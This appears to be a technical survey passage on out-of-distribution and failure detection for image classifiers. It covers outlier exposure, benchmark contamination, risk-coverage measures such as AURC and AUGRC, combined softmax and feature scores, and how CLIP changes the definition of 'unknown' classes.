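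A correlation across datasets could have other causes, since the large tests differ from the small ones in many ways. An experiment on CIFAR-10 provides more convincing evidence. It replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M and kept the tests the same, and outlier exposure did not match its earlier results. YFCC15M is far larger than the original collection, so a shortage of outside images can't be the reason.

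Zhang and colleagues had seen the same effect a year earlier. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with outlier exposure, using pictures from ImageNet classes that did not appear in any test. Outlier exposure had the best AUROC of all methods against near outsiders, 88.3%. One of the two near datasets was TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Against far outsiders such as digits and textures, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, less than several methods that used no outside data. The first version of OpenOOD had not kept the training and test classes separate. Some classes appeared in both, which Zhang and colleagues said had silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

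Both results are similar to the failure of Shafaei and colleagues' two-way classifier on a third dataset. They weaken the original claim for outlier exposure, that training on one large collection of outsiders prepares a network for kinds it has never seen. The training seems to help mainly with outsiders that resemble those in the collection. A developer who knows roughly what outsiders a system will meet can take advantage of this, but the method protects less against unexpected ones than the small tests had suggested.

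### Mistakes in the test data

All these comparisons depend on the outsiders in a test really being outsiders. Suppose a test for the cat-dog classifier contains 100 pictures labeled as outsiders, but 20 of them show a dog that nobody noticed. A detector accepts 19 of the dogs, correctly, and 24 of the 80 real outsiders. Its true false positive rate is 24/80, or 30%, but the measured rate is 43%. Even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 90%, since it can't distinguish the unnoticed dogs from the dogs labeled correctly.

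Contamination on this scale occurred in widely used tests. OpenOOD used the 10,000 test pictures of TinyImageNet as outsiders, but first removed 1,207 whose contents belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. For CIFAR-100 it removed 2,502, a quarter of the set. Older results that used the uncleaned pictures therefore understate how well the detectors worked.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found the same problem in tests for ImageNet, where 1,000 known classes make an accidental match much more likely. They cleaned existing test sets and built a new one, NINCO, whose 5,879 pictures from 64 classes they inspected by hand. Many detectors worked better than researchers had thought, because the tests had counted correct decisions as failures. But many combinations of a detector and a network failed even the simple checks that the three researchers called unit tests. *Revisiting Logit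 Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

Flaws in some test images also made detectors look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, because the processing had left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Wang, Vaze and Han still included the shrunken LSUN pictures among their six outside datasets in 2024, so these artefacts may partly explain the high averages on their small tests.

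Errors can also affect the familiar categories in a test. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited the standard benchmark for classifying documents, 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The best model in the literature had a reported error rate of 1.2%, far below the rate of wrong labels, so it must often have reproduced the mistakes. An identification code stamped on most pages helped it do this, because the code reveals where in the archive a page came from and so which label it probably received.

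Larson and Leach also tested whether document classifiers could detect pages that belong to none of the 16 categories. They compared these pages with two sets that did belong, the benchmark's own test pages and 1,002 pages from other sources. They converted everything to greyscale because colour alone would have distinguished the unknown documents. Using the maximum softmax probability, five convolutional networks had AUROCs of 84% to 89% when the known pages came from the benchmark, and 60% to 66% when they came from other sources.

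The networks had apparently learned to recognise the look of an old tobacco-company scan. The AUROC of two models that use only a page's text fell by no more than 3 points, which supports this explanation. Detectors in the full-spectrum test on ImageNet similarly rejected familiar things in an unfamiliar style.

Training on corrected labels raised the image models' AUROC on the pages from other sources by 8 to 10 points, so some of the detectors' apparent weakness came from bad training data. The remaining problem is serious. Among 13 models trained on the original labels, the best one accepted 59.5% of the documents from unknown categories when its threshold was set to keep 95% of the acceptable pages from other sources.

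## 2022 to 2026: the classifier's own errors become the target

The two benchmarks treat drawings of dogs differently, but neither takes into account how the classifier labeled them. From 2022, several groups of researchers proposed that a detector should decide whether the classifier's answer is wrong, instead of whether the input is foreign. The failure-detection row of the table shows the resulting verdicts for the five pictures in the cat-dog example.

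### Four fields with one stated purpose

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that papers from four fields begin with nearly the same statement: networks can fail silently when the data change, so uses such as medical diagnosis need a way to detect wrong predictions. The fields are out-of-distribution detection, selective classification, misclassification detection (telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones) and predictive uncertainty quantification (trying to attach meaningful confidence values to predictions). Yet each field's tests tend to exclude the other fields' methods. Jaeger and colleagues described three pitfalls.

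One problem is that the measures are incompatible. Misclassification detection uses the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, but many methods change the classifier as well as the score, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors that are hard to spot, with an AUROC of 80%. A new training method makes the classifier worse, adding 100 errors that are easy to spot, with an AUROC of 99% on those alone. The overall AUROC rises to about 93%, although the classifier is wrong three times as often. Research on uncertainty often uses measures that mix ranking with calibration and apply only to probabilities, so they can't evaluate scores based on distance.

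The tests also covered few causes of failure. Three of the fields tested almost entirely on fresh data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution detection tested almost entirely on new classes. Robustness researchers had built many tests with blurred pictures, unfamiliar hospitals and the like to check whether classifiers stay accurate, but hardly anyone had used these to check whether detectors flag the classifiers' errors.

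The last pitfall is that tests of out-of-distribution detection define the target by each input's origin, so a detector is penalized for rejecting a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept such labels in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier, but object to them in papers whose stated purpose is to detect a classifier's failures.

Jaeger and colleagues keep the usual score and threshold but label each test input 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A good score ranks the inputs labelled 0 above those labelled 1. Of the four fields, only selective classification already defined the task this way. The AURC also came from that field, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend it as the main measure because it penalizes a method that makes the classifier worse. In effect, they asked researchers in the other three fields to adopt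 selective classification's test, and those in selective classification to apply it to shifted data.

They made one exception, which was to leave out the familiar pictures that the classifier misread when testing with new classes. Counting those pictures as ones to accept would repeat the old mistake, and counting them as ones to reject would obscure the result for new classes. The exception is reasonable, but it means that no single figure in the benchmark describes performance on a stream containing both new classes and misread familiar pictures.

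### A plain softmax score is hard to beat

The benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues uses six collections of pictures: animals caught by camera traps, microscope images of tissue, a version of ImageNet with 13 broad categories, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Besides fresh pictures of the familiar kind, the tests include:

- subclass shift, in which a known category has unfamiliar members, such as a species of ape that was absent from training;
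- 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths;
- new classes, either held out from the same collection or taken from a different one.

The separation between fields had hidden similarities among three of the tested methods. ConfidNet (2019) came from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers (2019) from selective classification, and a method by DeVries and Taylor (2018) from out-of-distribution detection. All three train a network to produce a confidence value alongside its answer. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the network gives to the correct class, while Deep Gamblers uses a loss function based on portfolio theory that lets the network hold back part of its "bet". Jaeger and colleagues call the conceptual and technical similarities strong, but nobody had compared the three methods before.

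The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks. Each figure is the AURC as a percentage, and lower is better. "Softmax with dropout" averages the probabilities over 50 runs of the network, each with different parts switched off at random.

| Score | Camera traps | Tissue images | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 32.1 |
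| Softmax with dropout | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 31.8 |
| Maximum logit | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 27.0 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 28.5 |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 29.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 33.8 |

The softmax scores were the best overall, but some published methods beat them on particular tests. On the tissue images, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers roughly halved the figure for the plain softmax score. On new classes from a different collection, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis score tended to do best, as their inventors had reported. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes resembled the old ones, and the softmax scores generally beat them on corrupted pictures and subclass shifts. The dropout version of the softmax score needs 50 times as many runs of the network, which is impractical for some users.

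On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whether ConfidNet beats softmax with dropout depends on the measure. ConfidNet's inventors had reported a higher AUROC for it, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to detect. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 6.7% against 7.3% on CIFAR-100.

They also found that rounding had lowered the softmax baseline's results. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round the top probability to exactly 1 when the top logit leads the others by more than about 17. These answers all tie, so the score can't rank them. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. Some of the reported advantage of other scores on transformers may therefore be due to rounding.

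### The AURC gets a replacement

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that the AURC puts too much weight on errors near the top of the ranking. If only the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one answer, 50% when it accepts two and 33% when it accepts three, and the AURC averages all of these risks.

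Their remedy is to divide by all inputs instead of the accepted ones:

generalized risk = wrong answers among accepted inputs / all inputs

Averaging this over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). A made-up example with ten answers, two of them wrong, shows how the measures can disagree.

| Ranks of the wrong answers (1 = most confident) | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
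|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 4 and 5 | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The ranking in the top row puts more right answers above wrong ones, so its AUROC is higher, but a single error makes its AURC much worse. The top row also has the better AUGRC, which, unlike the AUROC, improves when the classifier makes fewer errors.

Whether the emphasis on top-ranked errors is a flaw depends on the purpose, since someone who will act only on the few most confident answers has good reason to care about errors among them. Traub and colleagues allow for this by keeping the ordinary selective risk for systems with a fixed threshold and using the AUGRC to compare methods in general. In their tests of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five. Small differences in AURC, such as several in the table of Jaeger's results, are therefore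 weak evidence that one score is better than another.

### Other groups reach the same target

Engineers who build safety monitors for systems such as drones and self-driving cars arrived at a similar proposal. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. The monitor's task is to reject everything outside that scope, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They argue that out-of-distribution detection was only a stand-in for this task, based on the assumption that a network can correctly classify the kind of data it was trained on.

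To find out how good a stand-in it is, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they could do because they knew where each test picture came from. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as familiar data, each with nine sets of foreign inputs: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool the network. With two types of network, that made 54 scenarios.

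Even in the tests with new classes, where any answer to a picture from a new class is an error, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, which were familiar pictures that the network misclassified. With altered pictures and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on how many foreign pictures the test contains, and it overstates how well the detector would do in use if foreign inputs are rare there. Suppose a network misreads 500 of 10,000 familiar pictures. If the test adds 10,000 pictures of new classes, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100, the same detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

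Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors and found that how well a monitor detected foreign inputs was a poor guide to how well it caught errors. Monitors usually learn what is normal from the whole training set, including pictures that the network gets wrong even after training on them. Targeting errors suggested leaving those pictures out, which raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%. The loss of precision was too small to show in two decimal places. One of their networks had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but such pictures tend to be outliers. The monitor draws a box around everything it learns from, so even a few outliers can enlarge the box.

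In April 2023, Averly and Chao posted their own version, which they call model-specific because whether a picture should be accepted depends on the classifier. Older conventions either rejected or accepted every picture of a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. Averly and Chao show that rejecting them all is correct if the classifier always gets them wrong, and accepting them all is correct if it always gets them right. Real classifiers get some of them right, and a better classifier should have more of its answers accepted.

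Like Jaeger, Averly and Chao found that softmax often beat newer scores at catching the classifier's errors on familiar classes. This held in their ImageNet tests whether or not the style of the pictures had changed. No score was best for both those errors and new classes. They also point out that new classes are easier to detect when the threshold doesn't have to admit the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 familiar pictures right, and its 200 errors all have lower scores. A threshold that must admit 95% of the familiar pictures lets in 150 of the errors. If it must admit only 95% of the correctly classified pictures, it can be set higher, at the 760th-highest score, and fewer pictures of new classes get through.

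Selective classification already had the same target as these groups, for data of any kind, but Guérin and colleagues cite no work from that field. The proposals to unite the fields added "out-of-model-scope detection" and "model-specific out-of-distribution detection" to a list of names that already included "failure detection" and "unknown detection", Kim and colleagues' name for rejecting both errors and new classes.

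### A price for errors and a price for foreign inputs

Treating every wrong answer alike ignores how serious each mistake is, which a user may care about. Calling a tumour of an unknown type harmless may be far worse than calling a cat a dog. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore gave the two kinds of mistake separate penalties. The penalty is 0 for accepting a right answer, β for accepting a wrong answer to a familiar input, and 1 − β for accepting a foreign input. With β = 0.25, the penalty for accepting a foreign input is three times that for an ordinary error. The operator can choose β but has little knowledge of or control over the share of inputs that will be foreign.

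They also explained why better detection of foreign inputs can make a system worse at this task. A score can improve the usual figures by pushing foreign pictures further below familiar ones, or by raising familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong, since the usual test counts them as pictures to accept. Part of the energy score's success comes from the second effect. The table shows AUROC values for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Both columns measure how well a score separates right answers from something the system should reject.

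| Score | Right answers vs the network's own errors | Right answers vs foreign pictures (average of nine sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| GradNorm | 60.2% | 85.2% |

ViM and GradNorm are later scores that add information from the network's internal features or gradients. Compared with the softmax score, the energy score is about one point better at detecting images from outside the known classes and eight points worse at detecting misclassified images from known classes. The softmax score doesn't separate these two kinds of image, but this does no harm if the system should reject both.

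Xia and Bouganis wanted to use the extra information without losing what softmax provides. Their method, SIRC, takes a softmax score S₁ with a maximum of S_max and a second score S₂ from the features, and computes

C = −(S_max − S₁) × [1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))]

They set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar pictures, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For a picture with a softmax score of 0.9 and an average S₂, the bracket is 1.05 and C is −0.105, close to what softmax alone would give. If S₂ is instead six standard deviations below average, the bracket is 21.1 and C drops to −2.1. That is far below the −0.32 of a picture with a softmax score of 0.7 and an average S₂. In the same test, one version of SIRC raised the average for foreign pictures from 91.0% to 92.6% and lost less than 0.2 points on the network's own errors.

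The formula for SIRC came from intuition. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best possible rule would be. Their cost function is

cost = (1 − c_in − c_out) × E + c_in × R + c_out × A

where E is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and answers wrongly, R the share of familiar inputs that it rejects, and A the share of foreign inputs that it accepts. The user sets the prices c_in and c_out.

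The best decision can then be made one input at a time. Let m be the true probability of the most likely class, assuming that x is familiar, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs at x. Accepting x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m) × p_in(x) + c_out × p_out(x) to the cost, and rejecting it adds c_in × p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the system should reject x when

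(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

If accepting foreign inputs carries no penalty, c_out is 0 and the rule depends only on m, which makes it Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the error term is zero and the rule compares densities, as in out-of-distribution detection.

With both penalties set to 0.2, the system rejects the ambiguous cat, whose m is 0.55, however familiar it looks, because 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, which exceeds 0.2. If the classifier calls an airplane a dog with m = 0.95, the same term is only 0.03, so the system rejects the airplane only if the density ratio is above 0.85. At m = 0.80, a ratio above 0.4 is enough, because the system needs less evidence that an input is foreign when the classifier is less sure of its answer.

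Softmax alone can't implement this rule, because it assigns all the probability to known classes. Suppose a picture, given its appearance, has a 90% chance of being an airplane, 8% of being a dog and 2% of being a cat. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the same as for a picture with an 80% chance of being a dog and a 20% chance of being a cat.

Nobody knows p_out, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace the density ratio with an existing out-of-distribution score. The rule has the right form, but its performance depends on how well that score substitutes for the ratio. They tested it with a version of the AURC that counts accepting a foreign picture as three times as bad as a classification error. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the foreign pictures, the new rule did best at 0.204, compared with 0.270 for the better version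 of SIRC, which used the same feature score, and 0.318 for the maximum softmax probability. With textures as the foreign pictures, the new rule did much worse than softmax, at 0.461 against 0.350. On ImageNet, a version with a different feature score did worse than softmax on all eight foreign datasets.

### What a classifier never needed to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that no score computed from an ordinary classifier can be a sound basis for detecting foreign inputs. Distance-based scores show whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and scores based on logits or probabilities show whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to give. Neither kind of score shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

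Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) that classifies 95% of its test pictures correctly. When the researchers showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from vehicles requires features such as fur and legs, which dogs have too. The training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

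To test whether this problem lies in the scores or the features, Li and colleagues built an oracle for each of four ImageNet networks. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the network's features, using pictures labelled as familiar or foreign. Real detectors don't have these labels, so the oracle should do at least as well as any score based on the same features. It still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes. Even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect.

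They call this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result. The oracle draws only linear boundaries, so a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. Still, the result shows that much of the remaining error comes from what the networks represent.

The rest of the error comes from not knowing which directions in the feature space to use. The Mahalanobis score uses all of them, though most don't help to separate a given set of outsiders. When Li and colleagues used the outsiders to choose the most useful directions and kept only those, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and photographs of plants and animals, so a developer who doesn't know what outsiders to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

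Scores based on uncertainty fail in a different way. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so high uncertainty about the label is correct even though the picture is familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Bayesian methods, which measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, don't solve this, because that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while foreign inputs don't become any rarer. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for outsiders similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

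Li and colleagues also reject density models, arguing that the density of x doesn't give the probability that x is foreign. Zhang and Wischik had made this argument in 2022, and Bishop had supplied the mathematics in 1994, but Li and colleagues cite neither.

Jaeger, Guérin, and Averly and Chao kept the scores and changed the question. Li and colleagues reject the scores themselves as a way to answer the original question, which they keep. Changing the question does justify using softmax in some of Li and colleagues' examples. If a classifier is unsure what to call a crowded desk, withholding the answer is sensible whether or not the picture is familiar. Changing the question doesn't help when a network calls a dog a cat, because that is an error under either definition, and a score computed from features that look the same for both animals will miss it.

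### Two scores and two thresholds

If errors and foreign inputs leave different traces, a system can look for each with its own score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) proposed judging such systems as a whole. The system accepts an answer only if an out-of-distribution score reaches one threshold and a confidence score reaches another. The paper's first measure, DS-F1 ("DS" for double scoring), is the highest F-measure that any pair of thresholds achieves. Recall here is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly. Suppose a test has 100 familiar and 100 foreign pictures, and with one pair of thresholds the system accepts 70 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 15 foreign pictures. The precision is 70/90, or 78%, the recall is 70%, and the F-measure is 0.74. Because recall counts all familiar pictures, a classifier that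 gets only 80 of them right cannot have a recall above 80%, so its accuracy affects DS-F1.

The second measure, DS-AURC, extends the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, and every accepted foreign input counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages these risks across levels.

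In one example, Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training pictures into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as foreign but had a worse AURC on familiar pictures, so neither network was clearly better by the old measures. The normally trained network scored better on both new measures. Across the OpenOOD benchmark, classifiers were more reliable with two scores than with one. The gain was notable for foreign pictures very different from the training data but marginal for similar ones, where dedicated out-of-distribution scores added little to softmax.

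Part of that gain is automatic, because either threshold can be set so low that it has no effect, and so the best pair can't do worse than the best single threshold. The measures also use the test labels to pick the best pair. A real system has to fix both thresholds before any outsiders arrive, and many detectors failed at this in tests by Shafaei and colleagues.

Two separate thresholds aren't the ideal rule either. Narasimhan and colleagues' formula adds the two kinds of evidence. With both penalties set to 0.2, a picture with m = 0.7 and a density ratio of 0.5 scores 0.18 for doubt and 0.10 for foreignness. A system that checks each score separately against the limit of 0.2 accepts the picture, but the sum is 0.28, so the best decision is to reject it. Dubuisson and Masson's 1993 pair of tests, for ambiguity and for distance, has the same limitation.

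The most recent work combines scores before applying a threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat the maximum softmax probability as the standard for predicting errors, and report that feature scores designed for foreign inputs do consistently worse at it. They say this is because most of those scores measure how well an input fits the known classes, which softmax already reflects. They remove the directions in which the training features vary most, measure in the remaining directions how far an input lies from correctly classified training examples of the predicted class, and combine this distance with softmax.

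The result, CANARY, was at least as good as softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks, and the three losses were within the noise. The gains were often small. For two versions of one network, they were 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC, with the larger gain where softmax had been weaker. The largest gains were on natural shifts, such as artistic renditions and household objects photographed from odd angles. Shin and Kim's main measure is the AURC minus the lowest value possible for the same classifier. Traub and colleagues had warned that this variant shares the AURC's flaws, and Shin and Kim also report the AUGRC.

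### When the answer is right but the input is strange

One objection to the new target is that an unfamiliar input may be worth flagging even when the classifier gets it right. A network trained on scans from one hospital may classify a scan from another machine correctly by luck, and a doctor might want to know that the machine was new to the network. Yang and colleagues made a similar point about medical images.

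Guérin and colleagues reply that each such flag withholds a correct answer and makes the system less available. At one level of artificial brightening, their CIFAR-10 network had lost about 13 points of accuracy but still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly. Rejecting all the pictures at that level would discard at least four correct answers for every error avoided. Averly and Chao likewise argue that blindly rejecting such pictures wastes a robust classifier's abilities. There is also no agreed point at which a brightened picture becomes out-of-distribution, whereas anyone with the correct label can check whether an answer is wrong.

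A better answer to the worry about luck is that a detector has to score a scan before anyone knows whether the network read it correctly. Suppose the network gets 60% of the scans from the new machine right, and nothing in a scan shows which ones. The failure label marks that 60% as acceptable, but the detector can't pick them out. The best it can do is score all the new machine's scans below scans that the network reads with 95% accuracy. Unfamiliarity then counts against an input to the extent that it makes an error more likely, and a hospital that can't tolerate a 40% error rate will set its threshold to reject the new machine's scans.

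That leaves unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles reliably. Someone may still want to know about them, for instance because a camera lens is getting dirtier. But a maintenance alarm doesn't require the system to withhold its answer, and it can be based on thousands of inputs instead of one. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues treat monitoring performance over time as a separate problem.

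Even the strongest defenders of the old question don't want every unfamiliar input rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* recommends that developers often try to make the classifier handle mild changes, such as noise or a different hospital, instead of detecting them. It also gives a reason to avoid outlier exposure, a popular remedy. A network trained with it on CIFAR-10 lost more than 10 points of accuracy on familiar classes under such changes, because it had learned to assign low confidence to whatever looked unusual. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the dog at night and the airplane, but still differ over the ambiguous cat.

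## 2021 to 2026: vision-language and language models change the definitions

The definitions so far assume that someone can say what a network's training data contained. This is easy for a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It is much harder for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, and harder still for language models trained on much of the internet. Such collections contain airplanes, drawings of dogs and dogs at night, so hardly any ordinary input lies "outside the training distribution". Researchers therefore had to define "outside" relative to something other than the training data.

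### CLIP and the list of names

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its own description's list, and in a different direction from the lists for other descriptions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists align, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

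To use CLIP as a classifier, a user types the names of some classes. The program puts each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog", compares each sentence with the picture, and picks the name whose sentence best matches it. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled pictures.

If the user gives CLIP only the class names "cat" and "dog", it has to label a picture of an airplane as one or the other, even though its training data surely included airplanes. Once the user adds "airplane" to the list, the same picture belongs to a listed class, though the network hasn't changed. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined "out of distribution" relative to the classes in the user's task, not the data CLIP learned from. Under this definition, a detector should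 reject a picture if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition.

Miyai and colleagues argue that the older definitions, including the one in the first Yang survey, cannot describe this task. The Yang survey's definition covers inputs that a model "cannot or does not want to" generalize to. The second half still seems to fit, since a user who leaves airplanes off the list doesn't want the system to handle them, but what counts as out-of-distribution no longer depends on the training data. Under the new definition, the detector should also accept both of the disputed inputs, the dog at night and the drawing of a dog, because both show a dog.

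### Maximum concept matching

The detector that Ming and colleagues proposed, maximum concept matching, needs only the picture and the list of names. If s₁, s₂, … are the similarities between the picture and the K names, the score is the highest softmax value:

score = max exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

The temperature τ is 1 in most of their experiments. Suppose the user has typed 100 names, and two pictures each have a similarity of 0.27 with their best match. For a familiar picture the other 99 similarities are 0.16, and for a foreign one they are 0.20. (Real similarities vary more, but these are in a realistic range.) The scores are

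familiar: exp(0.27) / [exp(0.27) + 99 × exp(0.16)] = 0.01115

foreign: exp(0.27) / [exp(0.27) + 99 × exp(0.20)] = 0.01072

In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures was about 0.011, which separates these two pictures. A threshold on the highest similarity alone would have been about 0.26 and would have accepted both. The scores are small because 100 equal similarities would give each name a score of 0.01. They do not directly measure the chance that the answer is right.

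Ming and colleagues explain that a foreign picture tends to be about equally similar to all the class names, while a familiar one is noticeably more similar to its own. They prove that, under an assumption of this kind, softmax with a suitable temperature gives no more false positives than the raw similarity. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, softmax lowered the false positive rate from 69.1% to 42.7%.

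The score also resembles an earlier method, ODIN. For differences as small as 0.07 or 0.11, exp(s) is almost linear, so the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the best match and the other names, as ODIN's softmax step does at high temperatures. This explains why raising the temperature from 1 to 10 made little difference in Ming and colleagues' test.

With a larger CLIP model, maximum concept matching averaged an AUROC of 91.5% in distinguishing ImageNet images from those in four out-of-distribution datasets. It beat several methods that need training on ImageNet, but not all of them. When a final layer was trained on labelled ImageNet images and added to the same CLIP model, the energy score reached 93.5% and the maximum softmax probability reached 85.7%.

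### The same definition from the open-set side

Open-set researchers arrived at the same definition. Scheirer and colleagues (2013) had defined an unknown class as one without training examples. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) adapt this definition by replacing the training set with the "query set", the list of class names, so an unknown class is one missing from that list.

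Their test uses each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice. The first time, the list contains all 1,000 class names. The second time, it leaves out the correct one, so every answer is wrong and the system should reject it. They then measure how well a score separates the correct answers in the first round from the errors in the second.

All six models tested did poorly. CLIP gave the right answer for 31,023 pictures when the list was complete. At a softmax threshold that kept 95% of those answers, only 46% of the answers it accepted were right. This means about 34,000 of the 50,000 forced errors also passed, a false positive rate of 69%. The best of the six still let through about 53% of the forced errors.

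The softmax score in this experiment has the same form as maximum concept matching, although Miller and colleagues list it only as a measure of uncertainty. Its AUROC with CLIP was 79.7%. This is lower than in Ming and colleagues' main ImageNet test, probably in part because removing "beagle" from the list leaves many other breeds of dog, while that test used textures, scenes and plants from other collections.

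Miller and colleagues found that longer lists of names led to more misclassifications, because each extra name is another chance to choose wrongly. Trying to list every possible object, so that nothing is unknown, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### Did out-of-distribution detection absorb open-set recognition?

Miyai and colleagues counted papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models for any of the old tasks. Miyai's co-authors included Ming and the lead author of the first Yang survey.

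| Task | Papers | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | 13 | Highly active |
| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 | Highly active |
| Semantic anomaly and novelty detection | 2 | Inactive |
| Outlier detection | 1 | Inactive |
| Open-set recognition | 0 | Absorbed into out-of-distribution detection |

They say that open-set recognition had differed from out-of-distribution detection mainly in how it was tested, and that the difference disappeared when researchers working with CLIP also began to split ImageNet by class. They attribute the lack of work on novelty detection partly to results on the usual one-class tests, which had reached about 99%. Sensory anomaly detection kept its old definition, because a scratch on a metal part is a defect whatever images CLIP was trained on.

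The count of zero for open-set recognition depends on how they classified papers. They knew of studies that used "open-set" for domain generalization, which means training a classifier to cope with new styles of picture, but left them out because they saw this use as a departure from the field's original aim. The count also omits the paper by Miller and colleagues, which appeared in March 2024, a few months before the count ended.

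Later papers still use the name. *OSLoPrompt* (2025) applies CLIP to open-set domain generalization, the kind of work that Miyai and colleagues left out. *Open Horizons* (2025) is an ordinary study of open-set recognition on CIFAR-10. CLIP had an AUROC above 84%, and when the threshold rejected 95% of the unknown images, it accepted more than 60% of the known ones, compared with less than 16% for two conventional networks.

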